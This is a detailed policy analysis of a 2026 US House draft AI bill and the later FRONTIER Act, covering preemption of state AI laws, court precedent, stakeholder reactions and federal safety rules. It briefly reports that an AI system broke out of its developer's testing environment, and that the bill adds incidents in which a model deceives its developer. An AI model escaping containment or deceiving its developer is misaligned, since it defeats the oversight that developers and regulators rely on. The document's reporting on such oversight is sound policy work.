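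Courts have used this functional approach with federal statutes on energy efficiency, air pollution, trucking and meat, although Bullock acknowledges that those statutes have broader preemption clauses. Under this approach, even a state law labeled as regulating deployment would probably be preempted if its main effect was to regulate development, or if companies could realistically obey it only by changing how they develop models.

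Bullock's main example is a Supreme Court case about pigs. Justice Kagan (2012), in *National Meat Association v. Harris*, explains that California had tightened its rules on slaughterhouses after an undercover video showed workers dragging, kicking and electrically shocking sick and disabled cows. The new law barred slaughterhouses from buying or receiving any animal that could not walk, from butchering it and from selling its meat. They had to euthanize it immediately. Federal rules, by contrast, let slaughterhouses keep and butcher pigs that could not walk if an inspector approved. (Bullock describes the case as one about inhumanely raised pigs, which is wrong but does not affect the argument.)

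A federal statute bars states from adding to the federal rules on a slaughterhouse's "premises, facilities and operations". The Humane Society, defending California's law, argued that the ban on selling the meat regulated only what happened after those operations ended. The Court disagreed. Kagan wrote that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" about how to run their operations. She reasoned that a state could otherwise impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced any other way.

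If courts treated AI the same way, a state could not control training by banning the sale of models trained in ways it disliked. That seems right, because a law against offering children any chatbot trained on other children's conversations would really be a law about training data.

*Harris* gives weaker support to Bullock's broader claim that a state law is preempted if companies can obey it only by changing how they develop AI. California's sales ban helped enforce direct orders about work inside the slaughterhouse, whereas a law about a chatbot's harmful replies might contain no orders about training. The meat statute's preemption clause also "sweeps widely", in Kagan's words, while section 121 expressly preserves state laws on offering and using AI products.

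Kagan also distinguished California's law from state bans on slaughtering horses for food, without deciding whether those bans were valid. When a state bans horse slaughter, no horses arrive at the slaughterhouse. But pigs often lose the ability to walk on the way there or after arriving, so California's law told workers what to do with animals already there. A state law that kept companion chatbots away from children altogether would be more like the horse bans, while one that told developers which data to remove before training would be much more like the law the Court struck down.

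### The reply to Bullock

*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, published in the newsletter *Out of Control* in July 2026, is a response to Bullock. Its author is probably Neil Chilson, who wrote the book *Getting Out of Control*. *About Neil* (2025), a biography the U.S. House of Representatives published for a committee hearing, identifies Chilson as a lawyer and computer scientist who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes emerging technologies.

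Section 121 of the draft would preempt only state laws on the development of AI models. Bullock quotes the section accurately but then describes it as preempting state laws on "AI development", which is broader. The newsletter compares a model to an engine. Companies put models into chatbots, hiring tools and other AI systems. They build hundreds of thousands of these systems a year, probably millions, but only dozens of significant frontier models. State laws that regulate "developers" usually mean the companies that build the systems, so much of what a state calls development would be deployment under the draft.

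The author also argues that companies can obey most state laws without changing a model. A chatbot operator can add age checks, parental controls, output filters, crisis referrals and human review. It can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. Many operators have never trained a model and would have no other way to comply. The author doubts that a law on AI systems would "specifically" regulate model development even if a company had to change its model to comply.

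The bill distinguishes models from systems, and Bullock should have addressed that distinction. But the author makes model development sound rarer than it is. The ban covers models of any size, and a startup that downloads a free model and fine-tunes it for its own chatbot is a developer under section 121. A hiring tool may be little more than a small trained model with a web page.

A court can also block a state law only in part, though both writers tend to treat each law as either entirely blocked or entirely in force. In *Harris*, the justices blocked California's law only as it applied to pig slaughterhouses, which had sued. Under the draft, a judge could strike out one clause of an AI law, or stop a state from enforcing the law against companies that train models while letting the state enforce it against other companies.

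### The readings applied to actual laws

The table compares the predictions of the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, Bullock and *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*.

| State law | Trahan's office | Bullock | The newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three frontier safety laws | Become federal rules | Fall | Fall |
| California's AB 2013 (training data) | Falls | Almost certainly falls | Parts probably fall |
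| California's SB 942 (marking AI content) | Part falls | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Not listed | Some almost certainly fall | Some probably fall |
| Texas's TRAIGA | Not listed | Almost certainly falls | Survives |
| Colorado's SB 189 | Not listed | Almost certainly falls | Mostly survives |
| Idaho's chatbot law | Not listed | Uncertain | Survives |

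Outside frontier safety, AB 2013 is the law the ban would most clearly reach, because the summary it requires companies to publish is entirely about how they trained their systems. Even the newsletter's author accepts that parts of the law probably regulate model development. California could point out that the duty to publish arises only when a company offers its system to the public.

The ban would probably also block one of California's privacy regulations, which applies to businesses that use personal information to train automated decision tools. California would keep its general privacy law, since Trahan's office lists consumer privacy among the general laws that the draft preserves, but this regulation specifically targets training.

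Texas's TRAIGA, a 2025 law that took effect in January 2026, is now part of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025). Some of its provisions, such as a ban on social scoring by government agencies, clearly regulate how AI is used. Others forbid people to "develop or distribute" an AI system with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes, or to intentionally develop or distribute one that describes sexual conduct while imitating a child. Bullock counts these as rules on development, but the newsletter's author replies that they cover systems, not models.

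According to *Texas 89th Legislature*, a summary by the law firm Jackson Walker, Texas defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. Someone who trains an image model to produce illegal deepfakes could well be developing both a model and an AI system under that definition. A court might therefore stop Texas from applying the word "develop" to that person's training work but leave its ban on distribution in place.

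Texas would lose little under the ban, because its attorney general already cannot collect civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. That limit applies only to penalties, so the attorney general could still ask a court to order a developer to stop. The newsletter's author therefore goes too far in concluding that TRAIGA prohibits "any enforcement against AI model development".

**Colorado.** On 14 May 2026, Governor Polis signed SB 189, which replaces the state's law on algorithmic discrimination. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) mostly regulates businesses that use automated tools to help make decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance and similar matters. Its requirements for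 these businesses, none of which concern training a model, are to tell people that they use such a tool, explain an unfavorable decision within 30 days, and offer human review where commercially reasonable.

Companies that make the tools must give those businesses documentation, including a description of the categories of training data "to the extent known". This clause is the most at risk because it covers the same subject as AB 2013. But companies provide the description with a product they are already selling, so Colorado could argue that the clause regulates an activity after deployment. Bullock's "almost certainly" may be defensible for that clause, but not for the whole law.

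Idaho's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026) would very probably survive a ban on regulating AI development. The act, which takes effect in July 2027, regulates operators that offer chatbots to the public. Operators must tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a protocol for referring suicidal users to crisis services. For minors, they must take "reasonable measures" to prevent sexual content and statements that simulate emotional dependence. A filter may have trouble recognizing emotional dependence, which can build up over a long conversation without any forbidden words, but the act requires only reasonable measures. It also protects a model's developer from liability when somebody else's chatbot breaks the rules.

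The signers also say the draft would endanger Tennessee's ELVIS Act and an Arkansas law on self-driving cars. A person can obey Tennessee's restrictions by not using AI to copy a singer's voice, whatever the model's developer does. The developer would have a serious preemption argument only if Tennessee took legal action against it for making a model that could imitate singers.

Arkansas requires a self-driving car to have "the capability to safely negotiate railroad crossings" before it may operate. If a car cannot do this, its maker may well have to retrain a model, so under a strict version of Bullock's functional test, the ban might reach the requirement. That would be odd, because a rule about which cars may drive on a state's roads clearly regulates how a product is used. The exception for deployment must limit the functional test at least enough to exclude such rules, so the Arkansas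 law should remain in force.

AB 1064, the vetoed bill that the signers use to illustrate the industry's argument, would have barred companies from offering a child a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct (DLA Piper, 2025). Governor Newsom wrote on 13 October 2025 that the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on children's use of chatbots (Newsday, 2025). The same day, he signed other child safety bills with protocols for suicide and self-harm (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children*, 2025). Supporters of AB 1064 hoped to pass a revised version in 2026 (Axios, *California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025).

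A court would have to decide whether the ban reaches a law like AB 1064. Such a law regulates whom companies offer chatbots to, which the draft leaves to the states. But it is much harder to show that a chatbot is incapable of something than to show that its operator took reasonable precautions. A company could argue that no filter would meet the first standard and that the state was in effect demanding a different model.

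### A worked example

Suppose Congress passes the draft, and a state then bans offering minors a chatbot that encourages self-harm. Two chatbots encourage a 15-year-old to self-harm. One belongs to a large AI company that trained the underlying model. The other is a homework app whose maker pays to use the same model and has never trained one. The state attorney general sues both businesses, and both claim that section 121 preempts the law.

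The exception for general laws does not cover the state's law, because that law applies specifically to chatbots. The attorney general relies instead on the exception for deployment, which covers laws on the "offering" of AI products.

The homework app's maker has a weak defense because it does not develop models and can obey the law in other ways, such as screening replies, referring users to a crisis line or switching to a safer model. The law should still apply to the app under either Bullock's reading or the newsletter's.

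The AI company's better argument to the judge is that filters miss too many harmful replies and only retraining would reliably stop them. It says the law, like California's ban on selling meat, in effect dictates earlier steps in production. The attorney general answers that the law contains no instructions about training, and that the company could filter replies or stop serving minors.

If the judge goes by the law's wording, the state wins quickly. A judge who follows Bullock's functional approach would first need to know how well filters work, and the two sides' experts could argue about that for years, which is the delay the signers fear. The attorney general would probably still win, because the draft expressly protects laws on offering AI products and the company has at least one certain way to comply, which is to keep minors out. But a probable win may not be enough for a small state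 with a tight budget.

The outcome could change with a few words:

- If the state required only "reasonable measures" against such replies, as Idaho does for sexual content, the company could hardly claim that it had to retrain its model.
- If the state required chatbots to be incapable of encouraging self-harm, the company's argument would be much stronger.
- If the state ordered developers to train their models not to encourage self-harm, the law would clearly fall.
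- If the state ordered developers to test new models for this before release, the law would also fall, because the draft's definition of development includes such tests.

The Future of Privacy Forum similarly expects rules on how companies offer chatbots to be easier to preserve than rules that require changes to a model's training, testing or design before release.

Texas already has a similar law, TRAIGA, which forbids people to develop or deploy an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to" encourage self-harm, whatever the user's age. The ban on deployment should survive, but it would rarely help in a case like this one, since few companies intend their chatbots to harm anyone.

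The teenager's family could also sue over a defective product, whether or not the ban blocked the state's law. A large damages award might push the company to retrain its model, but the draft preserves common law remedies regardless of how companies respond to them. These remedies are the sponsors' best answer to the claim that the ban would leave victims without recourse, although the family can sue only after the harm has happened.

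### Laws that states have not yet passed

The newsletter's author is probably right that few existing state laws regulate model development. But Bullock worries more about the stronger laws that states would otherwise pass by 2029, which a count of existing laws leaves out. Bullock writes that the frontier safety laws "were always meant to lay the foundation" for these stronger laws.

In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model state bill to make AI safer for children. One provision would prohibit companies from training models on minors' conversations, and the draft federal act would clearly preempt it. Another would prohibit companies from keeping those conversations for more than one year. States could probably still impose that limit because it concerns the handling of data from a product already in use.

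The bill also requires independent safety testing before children can use a product. Whether the state could enforce this would depend on whether the test came before or after the model's deployment. If a toy company built a talking doll around a model that another company had released months earlier, the test would come after deployment, and the state could require it. If the toy company fine-tuned the model first, it would be the developer of a new model, and the test might count as part of development. The draft would then give the state less control over a company that changed the model than over one that used it unchanged.

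The bill that California's attorney general announced in December 2026 would be a much simpler case because it is meant to slow AI development itself. A state cannot limit the pace of development without specifically regulating it, so section 121 as released in June would have blocked the bill for as long as the ban lasted.

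## Who else opposed or supported the draft in June and July 2026

Leading House Democrats, a few Republicans, several large unions and more than 200 state legislators had publicly opposed the draft or its ban on state rules before Demand Progress and its allies wrote to Congress on 18 June. The ban was the most common complaint. Critics were much more divided over the federal rules, which some liked.

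### The parties in Congress

House Democrats responded within hours through their own AI panel, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. Its leaders, Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, wrote in *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and that they did not support it "as it currently stands". They did not mention preemption or name any provision they disliked.

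Lieu, who also chairs the House Democratic Caucus, told reporters on 9 June that the draft left out too many issues to work. He promised that the commission would propose its own framework "by the end of the year", according to The Center Square's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*. He also faulted the sponsors for not building consensus before the release, Legis1 reports. More consultation might not have won him over, since he had already resisted preempting the states. Foushee went further, denouncing "any and all efforts to" preempt them, according to Jung.

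Bullock found the commission's criticism misguided and asked which bill did meet the moment if the most ambitious federal framework yet published did not. In Bullock's view, most of the alternatives in Congress stood out mainly because they were inoffensive.

Democrats also had a political reason to wait. Their House leaders were preparing an AI agenda for the November midterms, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If the party won the House, it could write a bill with fewer concessions to the industry, as Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) pointed out.

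Republican leaders were noncommittal. Speaker Johnson said he had not reviewed the draft and that the House would take up AI legislation "as soon as we are able to build consensus around a package". The Washington Examiner reported that Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called federal preemption a "non-starter". It was unclear whether the White House backed the draft, although Zweifel-Keegan had heard rumors that the White House helped Obernolte set his priorities.

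Obernolte still meant to go ahead, and planned to divide the draft into several bills because its subjects fall under different House committees. That could have made it easier for Congress to pass the less contentious parts without the ban, as the signers of the June letter wanted.

Trahan told Hendrix that the draft was "an opening bid, not a final answer". She offered to fix any ambiguity that could "swallow state consumer protection law", and asked critics who thought the audits were too weak which additional policies they wanted. She planned roundtables for later in June but set no deadline for introducing a bill.

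### State legislators, attorneys general and governors

On 16 June, two days before the Demand Progress letter, 203 state legislators wrote to Congress opposing the proposed moratorium on AI regulation. State senators Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the effort with Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, from Moore's office. Axios counted 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among the signers.

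The list of signers, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published with the letter, is good evidence that both Republicans and Democrats in the states opposed preemption, but it is less representative of the country. Although the list covers 42 states, 28 of the signers were from Vermont, only one was from California, and none were from Texas or Florida. One of the Vermont signers, Monique Priestley, also signed the Demand Progress letter.

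The legislators wanted Congress to drop the ban and offered to work with lawmakers on "thoughtful national policy". Demand Progress and the other signers of the June letter wanted Congress to reject the whole draft.

The legislators also wrote, inaccurately, that the ban would override state laws "related to" the development of AI models "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". The draft's wording is narrower, and it does contain a federal framework for frontier safety. Their criticism was stronger on subjects other than frontier safety. If a state restricted the use of copyrighted works to train models, for example, the draft would probably override that law without replacing it.

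State attorneys general had taken positions on preemption before the draft existed. The 36 who opposed the defense bill plan in November 2025 urged Congress to work with the states on federal rules instead, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, also opposed the Federal Communications Commission's efforts to preempt state AI laws, Broadband Breakfast reports. These positions suggest that many would have disliked the draft, although it is narrower than a blanket ban and would let attorneys general enforce the federal rules.

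The same caution applies to governors. Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican and a vocal critic of AI, proposed a "Citizen Bill of Rights" for AI in late 2025, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. The proposal shows that he wanted state rules, but not which ones he thought the draft would endanger.

### The campaign against Trahan

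ARI began running advertisements in Trahan's district on 1 June, three days before the final draft became public. The advertisements urged her constituents to call her and sign a petition, according to MacKenzie in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*. ARI and its allies, including Demand Progress, had already collected more than 4,000 signatures.

MASSterList's *Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle*, a hostile column in a Massachusetts politics newsletter, describes two advertisements and puts their cost at six figures. One shows 1960s civil rights marches and says that "AI oligarchs want to roll back civil rights" and that Trahan "is taking their side". The other plays "Amazing Grace" over headlines about chatbots linked to a suicide and a school shooting.

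ARI's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, was more careful in a Boston Globe op-ed that the column quotes. He conceded that the draft "does not ban every state AI law" and that it preserves general laws and many rules on deployed AI, but argued that this was not enough to protect the public. He also thought Trahan was right to seek federal standards. The advertisements left out this reasonable position.

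Trahan also exaggerated when she told the columnist that the draft makes the states' "toughest laws" national. The draft's audit requirements are tougher than Illinois's, but its deadline for reporting incidents is looser than New York's or Illinois's.

On 17 June, Common Cause Massachusetts, the Disability Law Center and local chapters of the progressive network Indivisible also asked her to reconsider preemption. They argued that regulators were already falling behind AI and that a three-year pause in state action would be dangerous.

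The Alliance for Secure AI, which signed the Demand Progress letter, was the critic most sympathetic to the federal rules. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control, according to Mollenkamp in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. He also defended the use of licensed auditors but opposed the ban, saying, "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts." That standard is slightly easier to meet than the "far stronger protections" the June letter demands.

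Labor and civil rights groups were less interested in catastrophic risk. The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants gave the draft a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to a few trillion-dollar companies. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, criticized the preemption clause. Trahan replied that "labor is not a monolith" and pointed to the draft's rules on disclosing layoffs caused by AI.

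Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports that Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights objected at an ARI press conference that the draft omitted civil rights. States could fill only part of that gap. They could still forbid employers and landlords from discriminating with AI, but they could not require developers to test models for bias before deployment.

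Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, said at the same event that preemption makes the bill "illegitimate as a democratic matter". This is hard to accept as a general principle, since voters also elect Congress, and the Constitution lets Congress override state law. Teachout's narrower point, that people need to be able to respond quickly to a fast-moving technology, is a better objection to a three-year ban.

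### What the polls measured

The Tech Oversight Project, which had organized the May letter to Trahan, released polls from both sponsors' districts on 4 June. In Obernolte's district, 56% of respondents opposed his "efforts to weaken California's AI laws governing catastrophic risk". In Trahan's, 63% gave a similar answer about state-level protections. The word "weaken" presupposes something the sponsors dispute. A question that described both the ban and the new federal audits might have produced a different result.

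Hendrix cites a more neutral survey from earlier in 2026 by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. It found that 65% of Americans, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. That is clear support for more regulation, but the question did not separate state from federal rules. Someone who answered "too little" could support the draft for its audits or oppose it for its ban.

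### Companies and trade groups

Public Citizen, a consumer group that signed the June letter, called the draft a "disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". The industry's public statements were friendly but hardly celebratory. NetChoice, a technology trade group, praised the draft most warmly. The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026) called it "credible and substantive". BSA's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, according to MLex's *US House AI framework draft offers 'strong basis' for talks, BSA says*. TechNet, a network of technology executives, welcomed the discussion without endorsing the text. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that supports a single federal standard, gave its view in *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance* (Maldonado, 2026).

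| | What it liked | What it wanted to change or discuss | View of state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetChoice | A federal standard, AI education, and penalties for people who misuse AI rather than for developers | "Aggressive" audits and data sharing that could expose trade secrets | Wanted one national standard |
| BSA | A stronger CAISI, research, and sharing of information on cyber threats | Definitions of models, thresholds, audits and reporting | Did not mention them |
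| TechNet | A "long-overdue conversation" about national rules | Nothing specific | Wanted to avoid a patchwork |
| Center for Data Innovation | Transparency rules, licensed auditors and a federal standard | More effective audits, and a computing threshold that keeps up with the technology | Wanted the ban's scope and length to reflect states' concerns |

None of the four asked for a broader or longer ban, but these supporters of a national standard disagreed about how strict it should be. NetChoice wanted lighter duties, the Center for Data Innovation wanted stronger audits, and BSA singled out the audits and reports for further discussion. Hendrix also lists the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, among the draft's supporters.

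Anthropic took a position closer to the critics'. On 10 June it urged Congress not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks that includes independent safety tests of the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). The company's proposed framework would also let the government block or deter dangerous deployments (The American Bazaar, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, 2026), a power the draft does not contain.

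Jung quotes Anthropic as adding that preemption should be "construed narrowly, with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority". If Congress put that rule into section 121, judges would decide close cases for the states, and companies would have less to gain from the long lawsuits that the June letter's signers fear. Jung takes Anthropic's position as a sign that the private sector had "started to sour on preemption". That is a lot to infer from one company, especially one that accepted preemption on conditions.

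### Support from think tanks

Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute was among the draft's most enthusiastic supporters. In *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal*, he called it "arguably the most important and consequential action Congress has taken on AI" on the morning of its release. Steidler liked that the draft concentrated on frontier models, cybersecurity and work, and left copyright and energy for later. He thought the federal government was uniquely qualified to review frontier models and that conflicting state rules would get in the way.

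Steidler also thought the industry needed a law for its own protection. Without a settled policy, each new president could start over, and the confusion would make harm more likely. People might then demand a moratorium on AI development itself. The draft would expire after three years, which would limit the stability it could provide.

In *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, Huddleston (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the draft "regardless of its specifics". Huddleston argued on constitutional grounds that if the country is to have an AI framework, Congress should write it, rather than the states or a president issuing "impermanent" orders. Cato prefers light regulation, and Huddleston did not endorse the audits or any other duty in the draft.

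### The June executive order and the export controls on Anthropic

Trump had signed one of those orders on 2 June, two days before the release. The voluntary reviews of new models last up to 30 days. The National Security Agency leads them and evaluates the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Bullock. Broadband Breakfast called the order "scaled-back" because it retreated from stricter oversight. It was still a change of direction for an administration that had spent months dismissing such risks. After Mythos, some officials had considered mandatory licensing, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's drug approvals.

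Ten days later, on 12 June, the government resorted to compulsion. The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, to ban foreign users from Anthropic's Fable 5. Because a company that sells to the public cannot easily check every user's nationality, the ban meant withdrawing the model from everyone. Bullock calls the result a "de facto licensing regime" for frontier models.

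A security vulnerability had prompted the action, and experts disagreed about how serious it was. Bullock does not take a side, but argues that even if the decision was justified, the government was caught by surprise, relied on legal powers not designed for AI models, and gave the company no due process.

The administration moved much more slowly against the states. Trump's December 2025 order had told agencies to act against state AI laws by March, but only the Justice Department met its deadline, Jung wrote on 22 June. The Commerce Department had not published its list of "onerous" state laws, which left the Federal Communications Commission waiting to begin its own work. The Federal Trade Commission's policy statement was more than two months late.

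### Whether a federal law requires preemption

Bullock generalizes from the Fable episode, arguing that without a statute, the executive branch and the intelligence agencies will still deal with dangerous models, but in a "haphazard, legally suspect, case-by-case" manner. Companies would not know the rules in advance, and the public would have little say in them. Bullock therefore thinks that critics who reject the draft outright underestimate the downsides of having no law.

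The episode is a strong argument for a statute but a weaker one for this draft. The draft would have given CAISI more staff and regular safety reports, so officials might have been less surprised by a dangerous capability. But its safety rules do not let CAISI or an auditor stop a release. An administration that wanted Fable 5 off the market would still have needed export controls or some other law. Anthropic's proposal would address the problem more directly by letting the government block a dangerous deployment.

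The episode also doesn't show that Congress must override state law. Commerce acted because of a model's capabilities, and no state rule stood in its way. Carson said that Trahan had "many paths" to federal safeguards that would leave state protections alone, and the June letter's signers made the same argument. In August 2026, the Fortune op-ed *Congress needs an AI framework now* warned lawmakers not to let the dispute over preemption derail a law that the country needed. It pointed to a bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, that would require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment.

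Bullock counts that bill among the few serious alternatives. But introducing an alternative is much easier than passing it, and strict federal rules would still need Republican votes. Bullock proposed narrowing the ban and strengthening the federal rules, and asked critics either to help with that or to introduce a serious alternative soon. House Democrats had promised an alternative only by the end of the year.

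## The FRONTIER Act and the fate of preemption from July to December 2026

On 23 July 2026, five weeks after the Demand Progress letter, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a much narrower bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925). It would still override some state laws, but only on what AI developers disclose about catastrophic risk, who audits them, and how they report safety incidents.

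The four House members who had joined them in releasing the draft co-sponsored the bill. That same week, an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Erin Houchin as saying this was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Suhas Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and admitted that the bill was "not perfect".

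The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* notes that the bill takes up only one part of the draft. The sponsors left out the sections on layoffs, education, research and cyber threats. Obernolte had planned to split the draft into several bills for different committees, and the sponsors do not appear to have introduced the full 269-page text.

### What the bill says about state law

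Section 9 of the bill, in U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), bars states and local governments from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in these areas:

- **Risk disclosure:** what a developer tells a state, the public or anyone else about its policies on catastrophic risk, its tests for such risk, or features of a model that bear on it.
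- **Outside audits:** checks by anyone but the developer on how it handles catastrophic risk, including any license or approval that a state requires before a developer trains or releases a model.
- **Incident reports:** what a developer must report to a government about safety or security incidents involving an AI model.

States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. They could also regulate businesses and people who use or deploy AI, protect minors from harm by AI systems, and set rules for their own governments' AI. The ban and the federal safety rules would be permanent, whereas the draft's ban would have ended after three years.

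According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the sponsors are targeting "closely related State frontier-safety statutes", such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Section 121 of the draft would have applied to any law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The table lists each clause's likely effect, based on the bill's text and earlier predictions about the draft.

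| State law | June draft, section 121 | FRONTIER Act, section 9 |
|---|---|---|
| The three frontier safety laws | Overridden | Overridden on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| California's AB 2013 (training data) | Almost certainly overridden | Probably survives |
| California's SB 942 (marking AI content) | Partly overridden, according to Trahan's office | Survives |
| Colorado's duty to describe training data to business customers | At risk | Probably survives |
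| A ban on training models on children's conversations | Overridden | Survives |
| A limit on the pace of AI development | Overridden | May survive |

AB 2013 would probably survive because the summaries it requires do not concern catastrophic risk. In most cases a judge would no longer have to decide where development ends and deployment begins, which had been the main legal dispute over the draft.

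Section 9 also leaves more room than the draft did for the stronger future state laws that Bullock had worried about losing. Suppose a state banned the release of any model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon. The ban would not require a disclosure, an audit or an incident report, so section 9 might not preempt it. But the state would have trouble enforcing the ban without demanding test results, and a company could argue that the ban conflicted with the federal rules.

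### Loose wording in the new clause

The part on incident reports is broader than the rest. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with no mention of catastrophic risk. Section 9 defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns a model, whatever its size. If a state required makers of medical AI to tell its health department when a model recommended a dangerous dose, a maker could argue that section 9 overrode the rule.

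The state would have a decent answer, since the heading of that part refers to "frontier AI" and the rest of the bill is about catastrophes. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) still warned that courts might apply the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers. Congress could solve the problem by adding the word "catastrophic".

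The word "new" is also ambiguous. SB 53 was already in force when the sponsors introduced the bill, so California could argue that the law's obligations are not new. A court would probably disagree, because section 9 bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them.

The exception for laws on deployers and users applies only if the law puts no obligations on developers concerning "model development, training, evaluation, or release". A state needs the exception only if its law falls into one of the three areas, so this condition should rarely matter. But a company could cite the condition as evidence that Congress intended to bar states from regulating model development altogether, which would revive the argument over the draft.

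Both supporters and critics of the bill worry about its timing. The ban on state rules would take effect immediately, while large developers would have a year to publish safety frameworks. The largest developers would not need a licensed auditor until a year after the government had licensed one that could take a new client. ARI expects the market for such auditors to take years to develop. In the meantime, states could not require their own audits.

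### Changes to the federal safety rules

The sponsors strengthened most of the safety rules and dropped a few.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the heavier duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
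| Minimum standards for safety frameworks | Commerce could set them | Commerce must set them within 180 days |
| Public access to audits | Summaries of combined findings | A summary and redacted copy of each report |
| Reports on risks from internal use | Voluntary | Normally every three months |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | Emergency orders by the Commerce Secretary |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
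| Funding | $100 million a year for CAISI | None authorized |

A frontier model is still one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Any company that trains one, however small its revenue, must publish a report when it releases the model and must report serious incidents. The heavier duties apply only to companies that meet both the revenue and the spending tests, so a company that spends billions on AI but has almost no sales would be exempt from them.

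The bill creates a top tier of "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Ordinary large developers need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Very large ones must also hire a licensed auditor to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, and the auditor must report at least every six months.

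The new deadline for incident reports matches New York's and Illinois's. A developer that discovered the theft of its model's weights on 1 March would have until 4 March to report it, compared with 16 March under the draft. The sponsors also added incidents in which a model deceives its developer, which the state laws cover but the draft did not. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm.

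But the definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than the draft's, because the deaths or damage must come from a single incident, as in the state laws.

The computing threshold could become less useful with time. The bill requires the Commerce Department to keep the threshold at a level that captures dangerous models and to account for better algorithms. Better algorithms let companies train dangerous models with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but the department could only raise it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, also on LessWrong, criticizes this restriction. The problem looks urgent because Anthropic said in December that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

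The bill's definition of catastrophic risk applies only to frontier models, so a state could argue that section 9 leaves it free to require risk disclosures about models below the threshold. That argument would be harder to make for incident reports, where the wording is broader.

The June letter had complained that a developer could ignore its auditor, and the bill partly addresses this. Within 14 days of an auditor's report, a very large developer must describe what it has done or intends to do to carry out the recommendations. The draft had asked only for corrective actions, "if any". The auditor then gives an opinion on the response, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the original report. But the bill still sets no explicit penalty for refusing to fix a problem.

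ARI's president, Brad Carson, objected that developers would still decide for themselves whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks before releasing it. He credited the sponsors for letting the government step in afterwards.

### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The June draft and the three state frontier laws contain no such power. A licensed auditor who finds such a risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours.

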